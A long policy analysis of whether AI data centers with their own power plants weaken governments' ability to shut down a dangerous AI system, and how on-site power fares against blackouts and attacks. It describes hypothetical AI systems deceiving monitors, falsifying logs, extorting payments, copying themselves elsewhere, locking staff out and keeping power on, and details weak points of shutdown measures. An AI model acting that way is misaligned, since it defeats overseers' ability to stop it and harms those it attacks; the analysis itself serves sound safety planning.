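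Whether a utility would fail independently is harder to judge. It has its own staff, control room and legal duties, and it doesn't sell the AI product. But a campus that buys 1,000 MW may be its largest customer, and its controls are also digital. The Volt Typhoon hackers got into a small Massachusetts utility, so a capable AI system might find a way into one too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, the AI also controls systems that supply power. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but in one like it, the AI would already control the outside switch.

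Officials also need to know when to use the switch. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on simulated crises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The officials relied on what the developer chose to share. If the developer missed a danger, officials might not learn of it, and a utility with an independent breaker could never receive the order to open it.

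Whether on-site power removes the third party depends on the type of plant. A campus that burns gas still depends on a pipeline company, which can shut off its fuel. If a separate firm owns and runs the turbines, that firm is also an outsider, though the campus may be its only customer. A reactor can run for a year or more between refuelings, and solar panels need no fuel, so a campus that relied on either would have no supplier that a government could call to cut it off. The claim that on-site power removes the third party fits those campuses best, but most planned campuses would burn gas.

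### Preparing for a loss of control

An outside switch is only one part of emergency planning, and the best-known study of that planning contains little about electricity. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It lists deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without human help among the warning signs that researchers have found in advanced models.

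Advocates of keeping AI compute easy to switch off describe gaps in detection, escalation and containment. Detection depends mostly on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Companies' safety frameworks don't agree on when to escalate, and there is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment may come too late if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough.

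Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and detection criteria. They recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and improve information sharing, including tracking computing resources. They also recommend that developers write escalation protocols, practice them regularly, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Power supply does not appear in the headline recommendations. A government that followed all of them would be better at deciding when a shutdown was necessary but would depend on the developer to carry it out, unless it also arranged a way to do so itself.

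Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" now appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what it means in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) sets out numbered warning levels. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, evidence that a system is strategically concealing its behavior, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. Officials who waited until level 5 to cut power might act too late, so they would need authority to do it at level 4, when the evidence is weaker.

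Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, proposes a framework for managing incidents after they begin. It combines containing and neutralizing the threat with resilient infrastructure and institutions. He puts power shutdowns in the most severe class of containment because they cause heavy collateral damage. Opening the breakers at one campus would do far less harm than blacking out a region, and giving each campus a separate connection makes it possible to cut power to that campus alone.

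### Energy policy as a wider set of levers

One advocate of using energy policy for AI safety warned in 2026 against reducing the idea to cutting the power. Disconnection is the bluntest way a government could use a campus's need for electricity, and most of the other measures would take effect long before an emergency.

Proposed rules would require a developer seeking a very large grid connection to disclose who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether it will train or run the most advanced models, how staff would shut it down, and whether its backup generators would let it ignore an order to reduce demand. Independent auditors would check the answers. Regulators could then control the pace of expansion by granting more capacity, or a faster connection, only to operators that complied. After the campus opened, its operator would have to report major upgrades, changes of customer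 and new classes of model. Rules settled in advance would allow officials to order a cut in demand during an emergency, and regulators could require physical, hand-operated shutdown controls that software cannot override. Grid operators would rely on a regulator with the right expertise to judge whether a model was safe.

Utilities can already single out one use of computers, cryptocurrency mining, and interrupt it. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, puts miners in a separate customer class and can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity company cut off miners when the grid was under stress. Neither policy was aimed at dangerous software, though, and a miner who loses power loses only income, while an AI campus might be running services for banks or hospitals.

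On this view, grid independence removes a source of oversight as well as a way to cut the power. A developer that never applies for a grid connection doesn't have to answer the utility's questions. Most of these developers are trying to avoid the long wait for a connection, but that wait would also let regulators control their pace. The advocate therefore wants governments to consider safety reviews for private generation, fuel contracts and equipment for island mode. Governments would have to do this through power plant permits or new legislation, but federal policy is currently speeding up permits for plants that serve AI data centers.

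The advocate also argues that physical dependence could delay an AI system trying to escape human control. Besides getting past software controls, the system would need electricity, fuel, cooling and the cooperation of staff. It might have to plan for longer, giving people more time to notice. On-site power would leave it fewer outsiders to deceive. This argument is plausible but untested, and a system that could copy itself to another company's servers would avoid most of the problem. The advocate accepts that energy levers are weak where dangerous AI is cheap, widely distributed, foreign or hidden. Energy regulators may lack legal power over computing, and a government could abuse disclosure rules to spy on users or favor particular firms. The modest conclusion is that governments should study these levers as one layer of protection among several.

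### What a worldwide halt would ask of data-center power

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe on the present course. It recommends that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work internationally, and later use it for a coordinated halt. It concludes that the other three responses all carry an unacceptable risk, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates that conclusion. A reader who finds this too pessimistic could still want governments to be able to halt AI development, since building the means does not commit anyone to using them.

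The Off Switch is mostly a system for finding and supervising chips. Barnett and colleagues list 35 interventions and rate the technology for each. A count of their ratings shows that 15 face no technological hurdles, 12 need significant work, and 8 lack a working prototype. Controls at the data center, including kill switches for chips, face no technological hurdles, while controls built into the chips or run as software lack working prototypes. This supports the view that physical access to a site is currently the more dependable way to shut it down.

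Cutting a campus's electricity isn't on that list. In the appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into last resorts for an AI system that has spread beyond data centers, including shutting down parts of the grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons. Grid independence would undermine the first of these. A regional blackout would stop household computers and everything else people rely on, but a campus in island mode would keep running any copy of the system it held.

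The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is more specific about power. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) would have to be in a declared, continuously monitored facility. Inspectors could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. If they could not confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to power them off, and inspectors or approved instruments would check that they stayed off.

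Enforcing such a limit on a large cluster would require acting quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned threshold, but 100,000 would need about 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. The chips in that larger cluster would draw 70 MW alone. If the site had two days of diesel, an operator who ignored an order to stop could pass the threshold about 17 times over after losing grid power. On-site inspectors would therefore be much more useful than a utility that could only cut off the grid supply.

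None of this requires a campus to use the public grid. Scher and colleagues would let large data centers stay where they are under private ownership, and inspectors can meter an on-site generator as easily as a utility feed. They value electricity data because it is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments can share it more readily. A utility records how much electricity a grid-supplied campus uses, but at an isolated campus only the plant's operator has that data. The coalition would therefore have no independent record until inspectors installed their own meters.

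Scher and colleagues write that consolidation would also make the chips "easier to surveil and disable" if a government broke the agreement. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that the monitoring could help an authoritarian government. They think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because superintelligence could give very few people immense power.

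### A runaway system and a defiant owner

The proposals so far respond to two different fears. One is that nobody will control an AI system, and the other is that an owner who does control it will refuse a lawful order to turn it off. RAND's definition covers only a runaway system, because an owner who supervises an AI closely and defies the government has not lost control of it. The draft halt agreement mainly addresses defiance, and it includes inspectors and meters because governments and companies might cheat.

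The owner of a runaway AI system usually wants to stop it as much as anyone does, but either doesn't know about the problem or has no control that still works. If the site has its own power plant, staff can open the breakers without calling a utility or waiting for a court. Grid independence does little harm in this case if people can disconnect the servers by hand. It becomes dangerous if the plant's digital controls share a network with the AI system, which might then keep the power on or lock the staff out. A shutdown switch controlled by an outside party would also help if the owner noticed the danger but delayed, hoping to recover the system without losing a valuable training run.

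If the owner refuses to shut down, nearly every claim in the case for an outside switch has to be reassessed. The developer and the software controls necessarily fail together, because the person refusing operates the controls. A utility's independence matters more, because the utility has no reason to share the owner's defiance and would probably obey an order to cut the power. The campus's own power plant is the biggest obstacle to a shutdown, because the owner decides whether it runs. The government would have to turn to the pipeline company that supplies the plant's fuel, to the courts or, in the end, to the police.

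When a company breaks the law, courts can jail its executives and governments can freeze its bank accounts, though neither threat would work against a runaway AI system. Courts may be adequate when an owner has broken a reporting rule, but they would be far too slow to stop a training run that could pass a legal limit within hours. Against a company, the advantage of controlling the power is mostly speed, and even a grid-supplied campus would take away much of that advantage by switching to its generators.

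A loss of control over an AI system can also lead its owner to defy a shutdown order. The owner might refuse because the company's monitoring, which the system has learned to deceive, shows nothing wrong. Officials could not distinguish this in time from defiance by an owner still in control of the system, and a means of shutdown that required the owner's agreement would fail in both cases.

The distinction also fails when a government owns the campus. If an AI campus at an Energy Department site ran on its own reactor, the government would be both the authority that might order a shutdown and the owner that might refuse. Courts and legislators could still object, but there would be no utility they could order to cut the power.

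## Whether on-site power protects a campus from attack

Having its own power plant makes a campus harder to interrupt for some threats but not others, although the cases for and against grid independence both assume that it does so in general. A blackout that starts hundreds of miles away, a damaged substation, hackers in a utility's control room, an attack on the campus and a cut in its fuel supply each disable different equipment. Backup power alone covers many outages, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary grid-supplied campus that has backup, such as the 100 MW example with two days of diesel.

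### A cascading blackout

In a cascading blackout, one failure sets off others until a whole region goes dark. Paul Stockton, a former Pentagon official, describes how this happens in *Weathering the Storm*, a July 2026 study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Protective equipment causes much of the spread. In August 2003, transmission lines in the Midwest touched overgrown trees and disconnected. The disturbance reached other lines, where protective relays measured high current and low voltage, just as they would during a short circuit, and disconnected lines that had no fault. Power plants then shut down to avoid damage, which left less supply for the same demand.

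Within seconds the Northeast broke into separate electrical islands, and most of them collapsed because their generation didn't match their demand. Two islands, one covering much of New England and the other around Niagara Falls, survived by luck. In 1965, a single relay in Ontario started a similar sequence that reached New York and parts of seven other states in ten minutes. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the voltage rose rather than fell, and each generator that disconnected to protect itself made it harder to control.

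None of these blackouts began with an attack. Stockton fears that China could start one deliberately, citing the Volt Typhoon intrusions and Chinese academic studies of how failures spread through the US grid. The intrusions are the stronger evidence, since some of the studies have a stated defensive purpose and US engineers do similar work.

A campus that can enter island mode is well placed to survive a cascade, because it only has to open its own breaker in time. Its advantage over a campus with diesel depends on how long the blackout lasts. In the 2003 blackout, many customers had power again within hours, although more than two million in Michigan waited over 48 hours. Operators restored service quickly because they could import power from places the blackout had not reached.

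If one of the three large networks that make up the US grid went dark entirely, operators might have no such help. They would need a blackstart, in which a small generator supplies the power to start a larger plant and operators gradually connect the separately powered areas. Utilities have never done this in the continental United States. After the Texas grid came close to total collapse in February 2021, the grid operator's chief executive said a restart could have taken weeks or longer. That estimate is untested, but if it is right, on-site generation would be most valuable in this situation, because diesel stores would run out long before the grid returned.

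A campus that disconnects to protect itself can also make matters worse for its neighbors, as the July 2026 event in Virginia showed. In a blackout like Spain's, where voltage was already too high, a sudden loss of demand would raise it further.

### Damage to substations and utility controls

In 2013, a gun attack on a substation in Metcalf, California, damaged 17 high-voltage transformers, and the consequences could have been much worse without backup systems, according to HSToday's article *Interdependency*. In December 2022, attackers shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 people lost power for nearly five days. A 100 MW campus there with two days of diesel would have needed about 60 tanker deliveries to last the other three, while a campus with its own gas plant could have kept running without deliveries as long as its pipeline worked.

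Backup power is enough for shorter outages. A fire at London's North Hyde substation in March 2025 disrupted Heathrow Airport, while data centers on the same electricity hub kept running without interruption, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

Destroying a transformer at the campus's own substation would cut off grid power for much longer. HSToday reports delivery times of up to two to five years for high-voltage transformers, and no operator stores enough diesel to last that long. An on-site plant could power the campus until the replacement arrived if it covered the whole load. However, the article gives the same delivery times for gas turbines, so a campus that relied on its own plant would wait just as long if the plant were destroyed.

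Hackers in a utility's control systems could interrupt the supply without destroying anything, and the utility might recover faster than it would from physical damage. On-site generation helps here too, but Stockton points out a limit to any form of islanding. Opening a breaker blocks voltage and frequency disturbances, but it does not stop malware, which travels over data links. A campus plant that used the same software or suppliers as the utility might fail in the same attack. In one industry survey he cites, more than 85% of utilities relied on inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, from companies with ties to the Chinese government and military. A campus that bought the same inverters would take on the same risk.

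Many large utilities run round-the-clock security centers and must meet NERC's mandatory cyber and physical security standards. A developer with an isolated plant takes over the security work but is probably not bound by those standards, because they are meant to protect the main power system.

### Attacks on the campus and its fuel

On-site generation does not protect servers from a direct attack, such as the Iranian drone strikes in the Gulf. It also means that a single attack could reach both the power plant and the computing. Nuclear Engineering International notes that small reactors beside data centers would have to meet strict nuclear security rules, but that an attacker who wanted to stop the electricity, rather than release radiation, might find other ways to do it. Public fear after any attack on a nuclear site could do as much damage as the lost power. The magazine considers large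 new battery installations arguably more vulnerable than traditional power stations.

Attacks on gas pipelines also threaten a gas-fired campus directly, whereas they affect a grid-supplied campus only indirectly. According to Stockton, the Pentagon believes that Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt a US gas pipeline for "days to weeks". In a two-week disruption, the 100 MW campus would use up its diesel in two days and then need 240 tanker deliveries (20 a day for 12 days). A 1,000 MW campus would need ten times as many. If the grid were down too, hospitals, water utilities, police stations and cell towers would need the same fuel, and trucks would have to drive through cities without traffic lights. Stockton found no data on whether fuel companies could serve everyone at once, but he doubts that many could.

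The Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, says off-grid sites can hardly avoid using the same gas transmission pipelines as utilities. One broken pipeline could therefore stop a campus and several of the power plants that supply the local grid. The risk is lower around the Marcellus gas fields in the northern part of PJM's territory, where there are many pipelines and nearby production, than in New England, which gets half its electricity from gas but has few pipelines to deliver it.

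Solar panels with batteries avoid this dependence and may not cost more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of off-grid gas, off-grid solar with batteries, and grid supply across the continental United States at equal reliability. With the value of starting computing sooner included, a solar design was cheapest in 85% of locations, or 55% if developers could build gas plants faster. The study did not examine attacks. A solar campus also needs far more land, and most developers have chosen gas.

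The comparison below takes a grid-supplied campus with two days of diesel as the starting point.

| Threat | Grid supply with two days of diesel | What on-site generation changes | New weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading blackout | Enough for most past blackouts, but not for weeks | Helps greatly if the plant can run without the grid | Gas must keep flowing during the blackout |
| Sabotage of a distant substation | Enough for a day or two | Helps if the plant covers the whole load | Turbines take as long to replace as transformers |
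| Intrusion into utility controls | Enough if the utility recovers quickly | Helps against lost supply but doesn't block malware | The plant's own digital controls |
| Attack on the campus | Servers remain exposed | Does nothing for the servers | Computing and main power plant share one site |
| Loss of fuel supply | Affected only if utilities also run short or tankers stop | Makes a gas-fired campus worse off | The pipeline |

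### Losing water, communications or staff

A campus needs more than its power plant, and Stockton's study is most useful on those other needs. He examines microgrids, small power systems that can disconnect from the grid and run on their own generators, as a defense for the whole country. An AI campus that can enter island mode is a microgrid, although it may be much larger than most.

He rejects microgrids as a national solution partly because of their cost. The United States has about 700 microgrids and more than 148,000 public water systems, and water is only one of the services people need in a blackout. Community microgrids cost an average of $2.1 million per megawatt, so one megawatt for every water system would cost about $310 billion, and many systems need more. A $100 million microgrid proposed for two to three square miles of downtown Cleveland was never built.

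That objection has little force for a single AI campus, because its developer can afford protection that a town can't. Commercial microgrids average $4 million per megawatt, so one for a 100 MW campus would cost about $400 million. Newkirk and colleagues put the peak load of 100,000 H100 chips at about 131 MW, which means the campus would hold roughly 76,000. At around $31,000 each, the chips would cost $2.4 billion, six times as much as the power system.

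Stockton's other objection, that microgrids are too small, applies to a campus as well as a military base. Most bases depend on the surrounding community for water, wastewater treatment and staff housing. Some water utilities store enough diesel for seven to nine days, but many other facilities have only a few days' worth. In a blackout of several weeks, a campus with a working gas plant could therefore outlast its water supplier. A campus that cooled its servers with municipal water and had no large water reserve would then have to reduce or stop computing. Operators could lower this risk with sealed cooling loops or their own wells.

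If a campus lost its outside communications, a training run could continue, but the campus could not serve hospitals or government agencies, even if it had power. Staff are harder to replace than electricity or communications. Turbine operators and technicians would have no power or water at home, and some might be unable to reach the site.

Stockton proposes much bigger islands instead. Grid operators would split the three US networks into multistate islands, but only if a cascade was imminent or the president judged that a catastrophic attack was coming. The islands would mostly follow the territories of the 64 organizations that already balance supply and demand, with small territories combined. They would rely on existing power plants, so they would need little new construction. Each would contain the water systems, ports and hospitals that depend on one another, and enough spare equipment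 to lose its largest generator or transmission line without failing.

The transmission operators Stockton interviewed strongly disliked islanding, because neighboring systems keep each other running by sharing power. One said it would "throw these advantages out the window". Federal investigators reached a similar view after the 1965 blackout, when Long Island's utility cut its link with New York City but still went dark. Some islands, including California, would never have enough generation for everyone, so managers would have to leave many customers without power. Utilities also fear lawsuits over the resulting damage and deaths. Stockton accepts that islanding might be impractical and presents it as the least bad option when a cascading failure can no longer be stopped.

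A multistate island would supply an AI campus along with its water utility and its staff's homes, which an on-site plant can't do. But if the island ran short of electricity, its managers would have to choose between the campus and hospitals. Stockton recommends that the few bases that launch strike forces have their own microgrids inside a larger island. Whether any private AI campus deserves the same treatment is a political decision.

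### The reliability of fully off-grid sites

Attacks are rare compared with equipment failures, which happen often. A campus with no grid connection has to cover every failure itself, as the Virginia site did when a fault stopped its turbines for a day in July 2026. Staying off the grid protects a campus from regional blackouts but leads to more ordinary interruptions, unless the campus also buys spare capacity.

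*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates a campus whose eight gas turbines just cover its maximum load. If the turbines fail independently, like the gas engines in the earlier example, but each is available 95% of the time, all eight work 66% of the time. A ninth turbine would let the campus cover its maximum load with any one out of service, and at least eight would work 93% of the time (0.95⁹ + 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸).

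| Turbines installed | Spares | Chance that fewer than eight are working | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 33.7% | 2,948 |
| 9 | 1 | 7.1% | 624 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.2% | 101 |

The campus would need 14 turbines, or 75% more capacity than it uses, to reach the 99.999% availability ("five nines") that data centers want. A developer can also back up the turbines with diesel generators, as Newkirk and colleagues do in their model of an off-grid gas plant.

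A power shortage need not shut down the campus. With seven of the eight turbines it needs, the campus could keep seven-eighths of its load running if the controls shed the rest fast enough. Training can tolerate that better than a hospital service can. But if an attack destroyed two of ten turbines, the campus would lose the spare capacity that the developer had bought for routine failures. With eight turbines left, it would be short of power about a third of the time until replacements arrived. The Regulatory Assistance Project reports delivery times of up to five to seven years.

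A pipeline failure would stop the spare generators too. If the pipeline failed for one day a year and the site had no other fuel, the campus would be without power 0.27% of the time, more than 200 times the downtime that five-nines reliability allows.

Liam Denning, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist writing in the Taipei Times in August 2026, counts this spare capacity among the main costs of leaving the grid. The extra turbines sit idle much of the time, which raises the cost of each unit of electricity. Developers accept this cost because an on-site plant can be running in about 18 months, while a grid connection takes four years or more. To get power quickly, they have also turned to generators on trailers, turbines built for aircraft and warships, and refurbished industrial machines, according to Gulf News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. Some of these burn more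 fuel for the same output, so a site that uses them depends more heavily on its pipeline.

AI training also strains turbines. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data center's demand can quickly rise by up to 70% of its rated power at the start of a training cycle and then keep fluctuating. The swings twist turbine shafts and make blades vibrate, which shortens their working lives. Tesla, which sells large batteries that could smooth such swings, helped pay for the research, but a simulation in *A Phased Development Framework* supports the basic concern. When gas turbines alone supplied the power, their output followed every rise and fall in the training load. The turbines kept running through the resulting voltage spikes, but the simulation doesn't establish how long real machines would last.

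*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes a training cluster as a load the size of a metal smelter that switches like a digital circuit, a combination that even the grid has never had to handle. An isolated campus needs batteries to smooth these swings in demand, which gives it another part whose failure could stop it.

Real sites have not been running long enough to check these calculations. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, published in October 2026, reports that operating on-site capacity had nearly doubled since June. In August, Gulf News put the total online at only about 2 GW, most of it at xAI. Cleanview now lists a plant's firm output separately from the total rating of its machines, but only when developers or permits disclose it. Firm output is the power a plant can deliver to its data center, and without that figure an outsider can't tell how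 much of the plant's capacity is spare.

Regulators may not know whether on-site power protects a campus from attack. The Regulatory Assistance Project reports that New Hampshire, Ohio, Oklahoma and Utah have passed laws that exempt large electricity users from most utility regulation if they are fully isolated from the grid. It warns that these sites would not be analyzed as rigorously as grid-connected ones. If they later joined the grid, they might lack the equipment that keeps a data center connected through a voltage dip.

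### Combining the grid with on-site power

A campus with a full grid connection and a full on-site plant can lose either and keep running. Suppose the grid supplies power 99.9% of the time and the plant, with ten turbines, falls short 1.15% of the time. If the two fail independently, both fall short 0.00115% of the time, or about six minutes a year. That nearly meets the five-nines standard. The isolated campus needed 14 turbines to reach that standard, so the grid connection replaces about four spare turbines.

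The strongest reply to the argument for leaving the grid is that a campus with both a grid connection and on-site power can use one if the other fails. Denning makes a version of this argument when he recommends on-site generation and batteries for companies that remain active grid customers. But the two sources may not be independent, because an attack could cause a blackout and a gas shortage at the same time. The grid connection also exposes the campus to voltage disturbances and, if its controls exchange data with the utility's, to some of the utility's cyber risks. Good breakers and separate control networks would reduce these risks.

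A campus with both an on-site plant and a grid connection may need both to run at full load. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that the AI infrastructure company Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant at a campus in Abilene, Texas, because the utility could not yet supply enough power. The plant and the grid together serve the first 1,200 MW, so if the grid failed, the plant could keep at most a quarter of that load running. Until more grid capacity arrives, losing either source would reduce the campus's computing unless backup power filled the gap.

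### Tests under realistic outages

Stockton notes that grid operators rehearse extreme events in tabletop exercises, because a real blackstart drill would mean cutting power to much of a region. He suggests opening selected breakers in controlled exercises instead. An AI campus is easier to test, because its operator can disconnect it from the grid without cutting power to anyone else.

A convincing test would start with the campus training at full load. The operator would open the main breaker without warning the control room and keep it open for two weeks, much longer than the stored diesel would last. The operator would also stop one turbine at peak demand and later close the gas valve, to see whether the batteries and diesel generators took over as planned. Throughout, the campus would have to run without municipal water, outside networks or routine deliveries, and with only the staff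 who could realistically reach it. Finally, the operator would shut everything down and restart the plant without outside power.

Independent observers should record how much computing continued as well as whether the campus kept power. They should run the same test at a grid-supplied campus with diesel backup and at one with both a grid connection and a full on-site plant. If the campus with its own plant kept training models for two weeks while the diesel-backed one stopped after two days, that would be good support for the claim that on-site power makes a campus more resilient. If both stopped when the cooling water ran out, the money for the on-site plant would have been better spent on the water supply.

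## Whether cutting the grid supply would stop a dangerous AI system

If a campus can train models for two weeks with its main breaker open, a utility can't stop it by opening that breaker. The safety argument for a grid connection depends on the assumption that a call to the utility would shut down an ordinary campus. No government is known to have tried this against an out-of-control AI system, so the answer has to come from law, engineering and a few related events.

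The most detailed study is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. It concludes that cutting power from the grid is "at best a weak backstop" and that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law.

The findings concern loss of control as RAND defines it. They exclude misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases officials can order an owner to act. They cover US authority over the data centers where companies run the most advanced US models for users. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites. Some of the findings therefore apply more strongly to an ordinary data center than to a gigawatt campus.

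### Six steps, with the power cut last

Colgan and his co-authors arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in steps, with cutting the power last because it is the costliest and least precise. The second step involves credentials, which are the passwords, keys and accounts that give access to other computers.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the company using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
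| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or a cloud provider | The system holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
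| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Officials must reach many private companies, and their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Only the last step depends on the public grid. The earlier steps, including a shutdown by the operator, work the same way at a campus with its own gas plant. A shutdown by the operator is physically more powerful than a grid cutoff because the operator can switch off the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply, while a utility controls only the grid supply. If a campus has no grid connection, officials therefore lose a weaker measure that they would use only after a stronger one had failed.

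Officials could reach the last step for four reasons. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might be unable to act. The AI system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. People might also take too long to agree that they had lost control. Colgan and his co-authors warn that these failures are linked, because a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

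That warning weakens the main argument for an outside switch, which is that it would fail for different reasons than the developer's own controls. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* suggests that failures of energy controls may be "only partly correlated" with those of software, company or chip controls. The utility's breaker is independent in that deceiving the developer's staff doesn't affect it, but the decision to open it is much less independent because officials would rely largely on the developer's information. An outside switch helps most when somebody outside the company already knows about the danger and the developer won't or can't respond.

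### A dangerous system in a known building

To make the case for a power cut, Colgan and his co-authors consider a moderately capable system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer can't switch off. They don't base the case on a threat to civilization, because officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in such an emergency.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation data center, a building where companies lease computing capacity or space for their servers. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments, which it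 presents as consulting fees. Nobody has a complete list of its credentials, and the firm's monitoring does not detect the activity because the agent has falsified the logs.

The scenario is fictional, but it is a fair test because someone knows where the agent is and the agent can't quickly move. A power cut would be useless otherwise. Even so, disconnecting the utility supply would be a clumsy way to stop the agent. Suppose it runs on ten racks drawing 100 kW each in a 100 MW building, for a total of 1 MW, or 1% of the load. The utility can disconnect only the whole building, which would also stop 99 MW of computing for other customers. The building's operator could switch off the ten racks and leave everyone else running.

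Cutting the grid supply would matter only if the building's operator refused to shut the system down, could not be reached or had lost control of its own systems. Grid independence would hardly matter at a colocation data center, which normally buys grid power. The obstacle there is the backup batteries and diesel generators, which could keep the system running after the supply was cut. On a campus where one developer trains its own models, a power cut would interrupt service for fewer outsiders, and the developer is more likely to be both the operator and the party that refuses to shut the system down.

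### Emergency powers that assume the site keeps running

A utility can open a breaker in seconds, but getting legal permission would take much longer. The obstacle is mainly legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), which reported on the Brown study. Grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, and they don't anticipate a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI system might copy itself elsewhere first.

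Colgan and his co-authors consider the courts the realistic route if private companies don't act voluntarily. A court could issue an order to the data center's operator instead of the utility, which would cover the generators and also apply to a campus with no grid connection. If officials have to go to court anyway, they have little reason to ask only for the grid supply to be cut, unless they expect the operator to ignore the judge.

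Officials have emergency powers over data centers' use of the grid, but these are meant to free power for other customers, not to shut down AI systems. Texas's Senate Bill 6, for example, can make large sites run their backup generators or cut their demand in a grid emergency. A data center that starts its generators frees that power and keeps every chip running.

Federal officials have used backup generation in the same way. During a heat wave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their generators so that households would have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The October 2026 emergency order that let PJM call on backup generation had a similar purpose. The energy secretary's advisory board has also recommended revisiting the Federal Power Act, the main federal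 law on electricity, so that the government could draw on data centers' backup capacity in public emergencies (EIS Council, *The Growing Federal Role in Data Center Infrastructure*).

These measures all assume that the data center keeps working after it leaves the grid. An official who wanted to use one against a dangerous AI system would first need an electricity shortage to justify the order. The operator could then comply fully without interrupting the AI. Using these powers more often would also give data centers more practice at running without the grid and a reason to store more fuel.

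A legislature could still write a better rule. It could model the rule on the interruption terms that Hydro-Québec sets for cryptocurrency miners, but a rule for AI campuses would have to cover the generators too. Colgan and his co-authors find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A law that named the right official but did not require the diesel generators to be shut off would have the same fault.

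### What happens after the breaker opens

Disconnecting a campus from the grid is physically simple, although a site fed by two substations needs a breaker opened on each feed. The equipment inside then reacts as it would to a fault on the line. Colgan and his co-authors cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The best-documented transfers to backup, in Northern Virginia, lasted minutes or hours. They are good evidence that a power cut would not stop an AI system at first, but weak evidence about what would happen on the second day.

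The table below assumes that a utility disconnects the 100 MW campus used in the earlier examples and that nobody shuts it down from inside. Each version of the campus has two days of diesel.

| Power arrangement | Immediate effect | When computing stops | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply with backup power | The campus moves to batteries and generators | After about two days without fuel deliveries | The grid loses 100 MW of demand at once, and users lose service when the diesel runs out |
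| Grid connection and a full on-site plant | The campus enters island mode | Not while the gas flows and the plant works | The grid loses whatever the campus was drawing, and users notice little |
| No grid connection | None, because there is no supply to cut | Not while the gas flows and the plant works | None |

Even in the first case, the utility's cut would shut down the campus only if the police also stopped the 20 tankers a day that could otherwise keep it running. If they let the fuel through, diesel for the whole load would cost the owner $600,000 a day at an assumed price of $1 a liter, which is very little for a campus whose chips are worth about $2.4 billion.

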